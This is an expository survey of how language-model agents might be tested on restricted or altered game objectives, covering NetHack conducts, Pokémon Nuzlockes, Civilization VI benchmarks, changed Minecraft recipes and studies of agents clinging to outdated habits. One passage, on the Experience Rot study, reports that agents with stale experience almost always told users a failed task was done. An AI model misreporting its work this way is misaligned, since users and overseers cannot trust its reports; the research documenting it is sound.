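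A player can also break a conduct without meaning to. Nicolaas's *Voluntary challenges in NetHack 3.4* lists eight ways to change form, including stepping on a polymorph trap and drinking from a sink, which has a 5% chance of transforming the character. The conduct list does not distinguish between a player who steps on an unseen trap through bad luck or carelessness and one who ignores the ban.

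The rulings also depend on the version of NetHack. NetHackWiki's page on pacifism partly describes version 3.4.3, but version 5.0.0, released in May 2026, contains more than 3,100 fixes and changes, according to LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026). A tester would have to check the rulings against the version the agent plays.

### Why conducts look like a ready-made test

Conducts have most of what a tester would want. The dungeon, monsters and items stay exactly as they are in the standard game, so a lower score can't come from new rules. The game also keeps the record, so nobody has to watch thousands of moves for a breach. (A program that reads the list does need to know that it leaves out "vegan" and "vegetarian" while the character is still foodless, because the stricter conduct implies the other two.)

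NetHack's conducts also vary widely in difficulty. Of the accounts that have won on the public server, 73.5% have done so at least once without changing form, 42.3% without transforming objects, 33.1% without genocide and only 0.8% as a pacifist. These shares are a rough guide to difficulty because they also depend on how many players try each conduct.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) introduced the software that most NetHack research now uses. It suggested that conducts could supply "a steady stream of extended challenges" once agents had solved the standard game, which they have not yet done.

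Combining conducts needs care because the combination may make the game impossible to win. Winning requires seven candles, and before version 3.6.0 some dungeons did not contain enough. The player could then wish for more, transform other tools into candles or kill monsters that might drop them, but each of these breaks a different conduct. An agent told to keep all three conducts could have no way to win in such a dungeon, however well it played. Version 3.6.0 fixed this by guaranteeing at least eight candles in one location.

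### How well language models play NetHack

Progress in NetHack is usually scored on a scale from *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models. The score is 0% at the start of the game and 100% for ascension, which means winning. In between, it is the estimated chance that a human player who got that far went on to win. BALROG makes one estimate from the deepest dungeon level reached and another from the highest experience level, and uses the higher one. In the first round of tests, in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, averaging 1.57%, according to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*.

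Models have improved a good deal since then. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the best game released on the BALROG leaderboard at 20.61%. It was one of five by GPT-6 Astra. They also cite a 2026 blog post, "It's 2026. Can LLMs Play NetHack Yet?", which describes Glyphbox, a harness that handles pathfinding and exploration for the model. The best of 37 games by GPT-5.2 with Glyphbox reached 12.56%.

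PRO-LONG is itself a harness that logs everything the agent sees and does, and the agent can search the log with code. With this harness, GPT-5.6's best first game reached 25.66%. Each agent then played five games in a row from the same random seed, with the log kept from one game to the next. The best score in any of these series was 40.8%. Over ten series per condition, the best of the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, so the harness alone nearly doubled the result. Some of the gain may come from remembering a particular dungeon, since the seed did not change.

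No agent won in these tests. The percentages overstate how close the agents came to winning, because an agent can reach a deep level by running or digging straight down and then die there, while a human who gets that deep has usually built up a strong character on the way.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) used the game's own score instead. Six agents each played 41 rounds of ten new games as a dwarvish Valkyrie, for a total of 2,460 games, and revised their notes and tools after every round. They received an expert guide to NetHack. The table shows each agent's average score in the first three and last five rounds, and the length of its games in the eleventh round.

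| Agent | Score in first three rounds | Score in last five rounds | Actions per game in eleventh round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,019 | 5,831 | 3,585 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 | 1,704 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 | 716 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 | 955 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 | 1,211 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 | 880 |

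Only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly improved, and its results varied widely. In the eleventh round, it averaged 9,015 points, but three of its ten games accounted for 69% of the total, so a comparison of ten ordinary games with ten restricted ones could easily show a large difference by chance.

Some of the failures were unrelated to strategy. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol mistook an open door for a wall because the text screen draws both with the same character. It declared the level sealed, went back up and finished with 119 points. Claude Opus 5.5 got past the same door and scored 15,718. Many such errors would affect a weaker agent's score on a conduct.

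None of these studies reports conducts, and there appears to be no published test of language models on them.

### Keeping a ban by failing early

Scoring the existing games by the conduct list alone would probably rank the weakest agents highest. A character that dies within a few minutes has made no wishes, wiped out no species and very likely never changed form, and it may well have eaten nothing. Claude Opus 4.8's games in the eleventh round averaged 716 actions, and a character starts with enough nutrition for about 900 turns. Actions and turns do not match exactly, since some keystrokes only open a menu and some commands last many turns, but many of these games probably ended before hunger became urgent.

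An agent can get deep into NetHack's dungeon with a very weak character. In one of its early games, Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 while still at experience level 1, then prayed at the wrong moment and died with a score of 576. The prayer broke the atheist conduct. But a character at experience level 1 has killed very little, so the agent may have kept the pacifist conduct, or come close, without trying to. It would also have earned credit for its depth on BALROG's scale.

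The server statistics avoid this problem because they count only games that ended in a win. That standard is too strict for current models, because every agent would score zero with or without the restriction. A usable score would have to combine progress with obeying the ban, and be compared with how often agents avoid the same action without being told to.

These runs would also need a suitable measure of progress. The in-game score rewards kills, so a pacifist who played perfectly would still score less than an ordinary player at the same point in the game. Experience level has a similar bias. Depth is fairer, but an agent could do well on it by digging down to level 11 and dying there.

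### Conducts that barely change play

The ban on wishes matters a great deal to strong players, who use wishes to get their best equipment, but it makes no difference to an agent that dies before it is offered one. The same is true of the ban on genocide, and largely true of the ban on transforming objects. The vegan conduct affects the early game, but ordinary food rations are vegan, so a player can still avoid hunger and mainly loses the benefits of eating corpses.

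A ban on killing would affect current agents from the first few minutes. Singh and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5.5's strategy as finding a digging tool to go deeper and, without one, killing monsters to gain experience first. Most of the jump in its score in the eleventh round came from three games in which it killed monsters first. The pacifist conduct would forbid this but still allow digging, so a tester could see whether the agent looked for another way to survive or just dug.

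But the fixed character would be a problem. NetHackWiki's February 2012 count lists 38 pacifist wins on the server, including 14 by Healers, 12 by Wizards and only one by a Valkyrie. A pacifist test with the usual Valkyrie would therefore be unusually hard even for an expert, and a test with a Healer would need new standard games for comparison.

The instructions would also have to change. In their NetHack prompt, Fox and colleagues advise the agent to eat before it becomes weak, note that prayer can resolve emergencies, and recommend engraving the word "Elbereth", which scares off many monsters. Following this advice breaks the foodless, atheist and illiterate conducts respectively. If a tester added a ban and left the rest of the prompt alone, the agent would receive contradictory instructions and could fail because it followed the original advice.

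An agent may not follow even a clear rule for a whole game. After the fatal prayer, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote itself a rule to pray only through a program that checks whether prayer is safe. This mostly helped in later games, but the agent still sometimes bypassed the check and died while praying. It had good reason to follow this rule, so an agent could plausibly break a conduct by oversight too.

### When the challenge run is in the guidebook

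Players have documented conducts about as thoroughly as the standard game. NetHackWiki's plan for pacifists covers the game from the choice of character to the final levels, with advice on geckos, Medusa and the Wizard of Yendor. Fandom links to players' accounts of foodless wins. NetHackWiki also has a page on restrictions that the game doesn't track, *Unofficial conduct*, which recommends playing on a server that records games to prove a claim.

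If a model on a pacifist run of NetHack played a gnomish Healer, bought protection at level 1 and saved its first wish for an Archon, it could have worked out this plan from the rules or read it on the wiki. Recall would be more likely, because the plan is so specific. The model would then be playing the challenge run from memory, just as it could the standard game. A tester could at least ask the model to write out a pacifist strategy before it plays, as *LMGAME-BENCH* asked models to write out the Ace Attorney scripts.

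Recalling the published plan would not be enough for an agent to win, because NetHack's dungeons differ every time and the plan depends on finding things that a particular dungeon may not contain. According to NetHackWiki, improving a pet takes some luck, and one option is to start many characters until one gets an early wish. A pacifist win would still show that an agent could carry out a long plan under changing conditions, but it would be weak evidence that the agent had devised the plan.

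If researchers let an agent start many characters and report only its best game, a lucky early wish could account for its success. A lucky start would matter less in an average over all games.

### Nuzlocke rules in Pokémon

The main Pokémon games are far more forgiving than NetHack. The player catches creatures, trains a team of up to six and fights other trainers. A Pokémon that runs out of health faints, but the player can revive it for free at any Pokémon Centre. If the whole team faints, the player loses some money and returns to a safe place.

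A *Nuzlocke* is a challenge run that makes these losses permanent. Its name comes from a series of comics that Nick Franco began in 2010. A Pokémon that faints counts as dead, and the player must release it or never use it again. The player may catch only the first wild Pokémon they meet in each area. Most players also nickname their Pokémon, which makes losses more painful but has no effect on strategy.

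The first rule changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose that each fight carries a 5% chance that the player's best Pokémon faints. In the standard game, the player only has to walk to a Pokémon Centre to heal it, so they can ignore the risk. In a Nuzlocke, the chance that the Pokémon survives 20 such fights is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the player has to withdraw it earlier, skip optional fights and keep replacements trained. Players of the standard game often let a weak Pokémon faint so that a stronger one can enter unharmed, but in a Nuzlocke this permanently removes a team member. The limit on catching makes the loss worse because the player can't just go back and catch another.

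A player can easily avoid much of this by training the team until it is far stronger than its opponents, as many people already do in the standard game. This is slow and dull for a human, but an agent can repeat easy fights for hundreds of hours. A Nuzlocke may therefore reward a familiar strategy instead of ruling it out, which is why many players also limit their Pokémon's levels.

Pokémon games do not track Nuzlocke rules, so the harness would have to. Fainting is easy to detect from the game's memory, but "the first Pokémon in each area" is harder to define. The tester must decide whether the floors of a cave are separate areas, whether a Pokémon received as a gift counts, and whether the player may skip a species they already own. Players settle these questions with extra clauses that vary between runs. The early-failure problem also applies here, since an agent that never leaves the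 first town will never lose a Pokémon.

The closest example of a restricted run by a language model is probably from Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project that livestreams Google's models playing the games. It has attempted the hard mode of Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow. Hard mode limits the levels of the player's Pokémon and bans items in battle, so the player can't overtrain or use healing items to get through a difficult fight. But Yellow Legacy also changes the opponents' teams and many of the Pokémon, so comparing this run with a run of the original games would not isolate the effect of the restrictions.

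Nobody appears to have tested the same model on the same Pokémon game, in the same harness, with and without such rules. Even ordinary runs are hard to compare. GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 108 hours and Gemini 3 Pro took about 424, but the developers behind the main public runs each built their own harness and had free access to only one company's models. As of late 2025, nobody had run full games with all the leading models in a single harness, mainly because of the time and cost. The difference of about 300 hours could come from the model, the harness or luck, and a single restricted run would be no easier to interpret.

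## Civilization VI when only military victory counts

Civilization VI comes a little closer than NetHack or Pokémon to a test of the same model with and without a restriction, because researchers have had models play it both with every route to victory open and with only one. In this 2016 strategy game, each player leads a civilisation from its first city to the space age, usually over 300 turns or more. There are six ways to win, and players can switch victory types off when they set up a match:

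| Victory | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| Science | Research advanced technologies and complete a series of space projects |
| Culture | Attract more foreign tourists than any rival has domestic ones |
| Domination | Capture the original capital of every rival |
| Religion | Make one's own religion the main one in every civilisation |
| Diplomacy | Collect enough diplomatic victory points, largely through votes in the World Congress |
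| Score | Have the highest score when the turn limit arrives |

Science is a natural default because it depends mostly on the player's own cities. A player needs research and, as Epic Games Store's *Civilization 6 guide to a science victory* points out, enough production to build what the research unlocks. The player can leave rivals alone as long as they don't attack or get there first. New technologies also raise a city's output, including science, so research speeds up further research. Research is rarely wasted, because better technology helps with every other kind of victory too.

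Conquest requires much more contact with rivals. In the forum thread *6otM159 AAR*, a player describes a domination win on turn 330. After defeating Gran Colombia, the player could not yet attack the Chinese leader, Yongle, because they were allies. The army took America's cities instead, crossed an ocean to wipe out Byzantium, returned to attack Yongle and crossed another ocean to Korea. Six giant death robots, among the most advanced units in the game, then attacked the last two capitals.

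An alliance usually helps a player who wants to research in peace, but here it got in the way. The robots, though, came from research that a science player would do anyway. If only military victory counts, a science plan that never turns to war cannot win, but much of it is still useful for a late war. As in reversed Nim, an agent could follow the old plan for a long time before it had to do anything different.

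### Playing Civilization through text

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families on the full game: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5. Each agent played alone against the game's built-in opponents. The harness gave it 76 tools for actions such as moving a unit, choosing research or proposing a trade. A typical turn took 5 to 15 tool calls, so a full game took thousands.

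The agents got information about the game by calling tools that returned text, and did not see the screen. The overview tool, for example, gave the turn number, the agent's income of gold and science, its number of cities and the rankings. Another tool listed its units, any enemies nearby and what each unit could attack. A human player notices much of this in passing, but an agent learned only what it asked for. It would not know that a rival was close to winning unless it called the tool that reports victory progress.

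All the agents received the same playbook of more than 200 lines, which the researchers had refined over ten games. It set targets for exploration and new cities, and advised agents to check progress towards all six victories every 20 turns. Agents also kept a diary with fields for strategy and for concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. The researchers had no usable comparison with agents that lacked the playbook, because only 21% of their earlier runs with very basic software reached a natural end.

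### Three wins and four defeats

The researchers report 23 valid games from April 2026, in two scenarios:

| | Ground Control | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to win | All six | Military only |
| Map | Standard size, one main continent | Small, shaped like a six-armed snowflake |
| Difficulty | Prince | King, one level harder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 wins in 6 games | 0 wins in 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 wins in 6 | 0 wins in 2 |
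| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 win in 6 | Did not play |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 wins in 1 | Did not play |
| Total | 3 wins in 19 | 0 wins in 4 |

All three wins were science victories, but the games do not support the conclusion that the models knew how to win by science and could not switch to war. The map and the difficulty changed along with the objective, and any of these changes could have made Snowflake harder. Only two of the four models played Snowflake, and one of those had not won on Ground Control either. Andrews and colleagues call their conclusions about the scenarios descriptive and do not claim that the restriction to military victory caused the defeats.

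Chance would also often produce this result. If the scenario made no difference, the three wins would be equally likely to fall on any three of the 23 games. There are 1,771 ways to choose three games from 23, and 969 ways to choose three from the 19 on Ground Control, so the probability that all three wins would be on Ground Control is 969/1,771, or about 55%.

Looking at each model separately does not show whether the scenario mattered. GPT-5.4 lost every game, and Gemini and Kimi each played only one scenario, so only Claude's results can be compared across scenarios. Claude won two of its eight games, and if the scenario made no difference, both wins would fall among its six Ground Control games with probability 15/28, or about 54%. The true win rate on Snowflake is also very uncertain after only four games, all defeats, since the usual 95% interval runs from zero to 60%.

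*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project, Digital Player, which used a simplified remake of Civilization V. It avoided the mixture of scenarios because it allowed victory only by conquest. It does not fill the gap, however, because its language models made only diplomatic decisions and the project did not compare them with a human or with the game's own program.

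### How many games a real test would take

A proper comparison would use the same models, map and difficulty in both conditions and switch off only the other five victories. It would also need many more games. If an agent wins a share *p*₁ of standard games and *p*₂ of military-only games, and *p̄* is the average of the two, the number of games needed in each condition is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

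The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 50% to 20%, the formula gives 38.4, so the test needs 39 games per condition, or 78 in all. Fisher's exact test, which is safer for small numbers, would need about 45 per condition.

According to Andrews and colleagues, a full game costs roughly $31 to $229 in model fees and takes two to eight hours. At those rates, 78 games would cost about $2,400 to $17,900 and take 6.5 to 26 days if played one after another on a single computer.

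Even this assumes an agent that wins half its standard games, while the agents on Ground Control won only 16%. If that rate fell by the same proportion, to about 6%, the test would need around 170 games per condition and cost roughly $10,500 to $78,000. A tester would do better to start with a stronger model or an easier opponent, so that the agent wins enough standard games for a drop to be detectable. Stronger models have appeared since April.

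Even if tests confirm that an agent does worse when only military victory counts, the reason may be that conquest is harder for everyone. Forum threads like *6otM159 AAR* may be a cheap source of human players for comparison, because participants play from a shared saved game and report how and when they won. A tester could give the same save to an agent and to experienced players, with only domination victory allowed.

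### Checking progress and keeping to plans

Because a win or defeat reduces thousands of decisions to one result, Andrews and colleagues also measured what the agents did during the game. Excluding routine calls such as ending the turn, only 0.96% to 2.13% of each model's calls monitored the wider game, such as by checking diplomacy or victory progress. The agents checked victory progress between 3.7 and 10 times per game on average, or once every 30 to 75 turns, although the playbook recommended checking every 20 turns.

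The agents did not check more often towards the end, when a rival was most likely to be close to winning. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the game ended. The researchers report that the agent did not check during those last 20 turns in seven of the defeats, although their figures for the individual models add up to eight. Without a timely check, the agent had no particular reason to change its strategy, though checking would not necessarily have prevented the defeat.

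The other measure compares an agent's plans with its actions. The researchers took concrete commitments from the diaries, such as founding a second city, and looked at whether the agent carried them out within ten turns. The score is

(commitments carried out + ½ × commitments partly carried out) / all commitments

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.2%, GPT-5.4 63.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.8%. Across the three models, the score rose only slightly with more time, from 57.7% after 10 turns to 63.4% after 20. After 20 turns, agents had still made no progress on 27.5% of their commitments.

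These figures come from 142 commitments in 13 games, and the researchers did not choose the diary entries at random. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the agents had kept each commitment. One of the researchers independently checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them. An agent may be right to drop a plan when a neighbour attacks, so a low score does not always indicate a fault.

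Poor follow-through matters in a test of conquest because taking a capital requires a long series of commitments. The player has to build an army, move it across the map, bring weapons that can break the walls and replace losses. An agent might understand that it must conquer and write a sensible plan, but not carry it out. Its defeat would look the same as that of an agent that never stopped pursuing science.

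### Reading strategy from action logs

One way to separate these cases is to divide the work between a language model and the game's own program. In Chen and colleagues' Vox Deorum system for Civilization V, the model picks a type of victory, sets priorities and chooses research, while the program moves the units and fights the battles. If such a model had to win by conquest but kept pursuing science, poor handling of the army could not explain this. In 2,327 games that also allowed other types of victory, two open models won about as often as the program did when it made the strategic decisions itself.

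A later study built on this system, also called *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), recorded which type of victory each of seven language models was pursuing on every turn across 307 eight-player games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65.0% of its game time on science, or 77.6% when another model summarised parts of the game for it. Most of the models changed their target between two and six times per game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in program. They usually switched when their estimated chance of winning was already below one in eight, an equal share among eight players.

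That timing helps in judging whether an agent has adapted. An agent that understands that only military victory counts should prepare for war from the start, whereas one that turns to war after its science plan has failed is reacting to defeat. Both might eventually attack and lose, but their logs would differ within the first few dozen turns.

The later study by Chen and colleagues also offers a finer measure than wins, using programs trained to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game on each turn. The game's own score was a reasonable guide only for domination victories, so comparing scores between a science game and a military-only game could mislead, at least if Civilization VI works similarly. The programs would need retraining for a military-only game, since a lead in culture, for example, no longer brings a player closer to a win. Testing would still take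 many games, as some models' ratings settled after 20 to 30 games but others took 50 to 60.

In Civilization VI, where the agent controls everything itself, a tester would have to infer its strategy from its actions. The idea is older than language models: *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013) modelled Civilization IV players by preferences such as culture, science and military. The tool calls in a log could reveal a good deal about whether an agent had reorganised its play around conquest:

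| Part of the log | Typical of a science plan | Typical of a conquest plan |
|---|---|---|
| City production | Science buildings, with units mainly for defence | An attacking army and siege weapons, then replacements |
| Research | The shortest route to the space projects | The next unit that can beat a neighbour's defences |
| Exploration | Sites for new cities | Rival capitals and ways to reach them |
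| Diplomacy | Friendship with as many rivals as possible | Peace with distant rivals, but no alliance with the next target |
| Unit movements | Close to home | Towards a rival capital |

No single row would be conclusive, because a large army may be there for defence, especially at a higher difficulty, and heavy spending on science may be preparation for a late war. The strongest evidence would be actions that make little sense when pursuing a science victory, such as turning down an alliance with a harmless neighbour whose capital is the agent's next target. The tester would also need logs of the same agent on the same map with all six victory types available, since some models may play aggressively whatever the objective.

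The diary adds the agent's stated intention. If the agent plans for conquest while its cities keep building for science, it has understood the objective but not acted on it. If its army reaches a capital and loses, the weakness is in the fighting. Captures are easy to find because, according to Glama's tool list for *civ6-mcp*, the agent must give a command to keep, raze or liberate each captured city.

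Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of the Snowflake games. Andrews and colleagues plot the score and number of cities for every game, but do not describe how the two models fought the four military-only ones. The public repository's introduction, which Glama reproduces, covers how to run the software and does not discuss those games either. But the researchers have released the raw logs of all 23 games. Four games are too few to compare win rates, but readers could use the logs to check whether Claude or GPT-5.4 ever sent an army towards a rival capital, and on which turn it began to prepare.

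## Games in which the usual tool or plan stops working

After an unannounced change, an agent first has to notice that something is different. Often the only sign is that a familiar action stops working, such as when a recipe produces nothing or a key doesn't open a chest. The agent then has to decide whether the game has changed or it was just unlucky or made a mistake. It wastes turns if it gives up on the usual plan too late, but if it gives up too early, it abandons a plan that was still the best one.

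Most tests of this kind change a game's rules but not its goal. They are still useful for judging how agents handle altered objectives, because what an agent has learned conflicts with what now works. However, a low score may mean that the agent never noticed the change or that it noticed but found no better approach, so a tester has to check what it tried.

### Minecraft with different recipes

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) changed the Minecraft recipes that lead from wood to diamonds. They removed some requirements and added others, so some of the crafting information in guides and wikis was no longer true. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

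One of the agents, VOYAGER, uses the language model's knowledge of Minecraft to decide what to make next. ADAM, Yu and Lu's agent, tries to do without that knowledge. Its actions are labelled with letters, so it can't tell from a name that an action collects wood. It performs each new action several times while carrying every kind of item it has found, and records which items it uses up and gains. The language model then guesses which items were necessary, and ADAM tests the guess by leaving out one item at a time. If the model guesses that planks require a log and a crafting table, ADAM tries again without the table, still gets planks, and removes the table from the requirements.

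Each agent had three attempts of up to 200 steps. The table shows the average number of steps to reach each goal, first in the normal game and then with the changed recipes. The number of successful attempts is in brackets.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOYAGER | 8 (3) → 95 (2) | 10 (3) → 152 (2) | 27 (3) → never | 113 (2) → never |
| ReAct | 51 (2) → 91 (2) | 96 (1) → 139 (1) | never → never | never → never |
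| Reflexion | 60 (3) → 76 (2) | 122 (2) → 120 (2) | never → never | never → never |
| AutoGPT | 49 (2) → 82 (2) | 103 (2) → 124 (1) | never → never | never → never |
| ADAM | 23 (3) → 28 (3) | 33 (3) → 52 (3) | 53 (3) → 94 (3) | 68 (3) → 109 (2) |

In the normal game, VOYAGER made its first tools much faster than ADAM, which had to learn everything by experiment. With the changed recipes, VOYAGER needed about 12 times as many steps to make a wooden tool and never made an iron one. ADAM, a rough reference player, needed 1.2 to 1.8 times as many steps as before, so the changed game was probably somewhat harder, but not nearly hard enough to explain VOYAGER's results.

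However, VOYAGER's failure could have causes other than the model relying on the old recipes. When VOYAGER fails to craft something, its harness lists the missing ingredients, and Yu and Lu kept these messages even where they no longer matched the recipes. The messages may therefore have led the agent to collect the wrong materials. ADAM also had an advantage because, while learning, it could start with any items it had already discovered.

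Another experiment better compares models with and without useful prior knowledge. Yu and Lu varied the language model that makes ADAM's guesses and counted in how many of 35 cases ADAM ended up with the right requirements. They also trained two of the models on questions and answers about the real recipes.

| Model | Normal recipes | Changed recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 35 |
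| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on the real recipes | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on the real recipes | 5 | 0 |

The extra training helped Llama 2 70B with the normal recipes but not with the changed ones, as one would expect if it had added knowledge of Minecraft without improving the model's reasoning. The GPT-4 models had the most knowledge of the real recipes, yet the changes did not lower their performance. However, their task was easier than VOYAGER's, because ADAM gave them a record of what each action had used and produced, whereas VOYAGER had to detect on its own that its knowledge was out of date.

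### When to give up on a familiar tool

Yu and Lu's experiments can't show whether an agent gave up on a recipe at the right time, because nobody had worked out the right time. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) designed a text game simple enough for them to calculate it. To leave a room, the player has to clear up to three obstacles, such as a locked chest. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer.

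Normally the key opens a chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. For some chests the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt gives the message "nothing", so the player can't tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or the rule has changed.

Let *v* be the share of chests with the changed rule. If the rule has changed, the key is certain to fail every time. If it hasn't, the chance of *k* failures in a row is 0.2^*k*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rule has changed after *k* failures is

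π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

Suppose the player has one attempt left. The key works only if the rule is unchanged and the key doesn't jam, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer works with probability π. Switching to the hammer is therefore better when π > 0.8 × (1 − π), or when π is above about 0.44.

The next table applies the formula to three values of *v*. The study works through the 5% and 30% cases, and the 10% case uses the same calculation.

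| Share of chests changed | Probability of a change after one failure | After two failures | After three failures | When to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 57% | 87% | After two failures |
| 10% | 36% | 74% | 93% | After two failures |
| 30% | 68% | 91% | 98% | After one failure |

Each failure multiplies the odds that the chest has changed by five. One failure therefore justifies switching if more than about 14% of chests have changed, and two failures justify it if more than about 3% have. An agent that tries the key again after a failure may be acting sensibly, so repetition alone is not a sign of memorised play. A tester can get a clear result by disabling a tool that never fails in the standard game, since a single failure is then conclusive as long as the agent used the tool correctly.

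The calculation also depends on this being the last attempt. A player with two attempts left could try both tools, and the order would not affect the chance of success. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore limited the number of moves so that the agent had to commit to one tool.

### What training does to switching

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million of these games, produced by a scripted player. The player started with the key and, after each failure, switched to the hammer with probability π. For example, when 5% of chests had changed, it switched 57% of the time after two failures, although always switching was the best choice at that point. The models learned to hedge in almost exactly the same way.

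The researchers then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. Since the key produced most of the wins, this might have made the models cling to it. Instead, they moved towards the better choice in both directions:

| Situation | Better tool | Chance of choosing the hammer before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
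| 5% of chests changed, one failure | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of chests changed, two failures | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of chests changed, one failure | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

The training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible play.

The result was different when the original games rarely showed a player switching in time. When the scripted players switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When they switched in one of every 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training cut the model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

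The training method explains why. The model plays the same puzzle several times, and the method compares each result with the group's average. If one of four attempts wins, the average is 0.25, so the method strengthens the choices in the winning attempt by 0.75 and weakens those in each losing attempt by 0.25. If all four win or all four lose, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. It can therefore learn to use the hammer only from groups in which at least one attempt uses it and wins, while it keeps earning rewards for using the key on ordinary chests.

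Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the number of such groups they expected before training. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 expected groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. The researchers then gave four or eight times as much training to the models that had seen a switch in one of 232 decisions. Of these runs, 15 of 20 learned to switch, almost exactly as predicted, so the earlier runs had failed for lack of practice.

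In 210 runs that varied how common the switch was, the model learned to switch for none of the nine tools tested in 138 runs and for all nine in 53. In one run, the model never tried the alternative to one of the tools during training, yet its chance of switching for that tool rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned a general rule to try the other tool when the usual one fails.

Training on a standard game could produce memorised play if the usual plan nearly always wins, because the agent then seldom tries anything else and alternatives have little chance to earn a reward. SpireZero had a similar problem with the card Forgotten Ritual, which it never took and so could not rediscover. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem, but it needs situations in which an alternative wins and an agent that sometimes tries it.

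It is uncertain how well this carries over to large models. The largest model in the study had 85 million parameters, and the games used a vocabulary of 108 words. The researchers also tested single decisions by OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters. After one failure, its final version switched away from the failed tool 95% of the time if it associated that tool weakly with the obstacle, and 74% of the time if the association was strong. The ideal player would switch less often than this if changes were rare. OLMo-3-7B could not play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to repeat the reinforcement learning on it.

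### When the old action still seems to work

The player in the chest game sees each failure, but a change is harder to notice if the old action appears to succeed. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside games, with a calendar, a task list and a mail program. An agent first completed one task, such as scheduling a meeting. The service then changed one detail without warning, for example by renaming the field "attendees" to "guests", and the agent got a similar task. If the agent used the old field, the service accepted the request but saved a meeting with no participants.

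In some cases the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest. Agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time, because their guesses were often right. Agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, while agents with outdated experience succeeded only 23% of the time.

With complete documentation, agents new to the task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, while agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 26% to 49% of the time. The 49% is for cases where the tool description visible to the agent listed the new field. The experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

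Xu and colleagues compare this with the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved several problems by one method keep using it when a simpler one is available. The psychologist Abraham Luchins described the effect in 1942. Xu and colleagues say only that the behaviour looks similar and don't claim a common cause. The agents' habit came from a task earlier in the same conversation, so contamination can't explain it. If an agent plays the standard game first and keeps its notes, those notes alone could lower its score on the altered game, so each version should start with a fresh agent.

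Telling the agents that the service had been updated barely helped. Having them check the saved result after each action did help, but it required more than twice as many calls to the model.

A tester can measure how much an unannounced change lowers scores by running the same task without it. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models on simulated decisions in fields such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined which of four actions was best in each case, and the agents could investigate it by testing cases of their own. Partway through, the rule stopped using one factor, began using another, and reversed the effect of a third. Scores were 6.2 points higher on average without the change, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100.

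The gains varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points, GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing, and the weakest models gained less than one point because they had barely learned the original rule. An agent that never learned the old rule has nothing to unlearn, so a small loss is a good sign only in an agent that was doing well before the change. The researchers also scored how accurately each model identified what had changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which made the best decisions overall, scored 64%, compared with 48% for GPT-6 Sol and 10% for GPT-6 Luna.

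### Moving the goal in the middle of a game

Turn Bench (2026) comes closer to altering the objective, because some of its games change the goal during play. According to zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, two people built it for a competition run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, where it won the prize for tests of planning and self-control.

In the Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Each of the four variants changes the target partway through, and the player may have to switch strategy.

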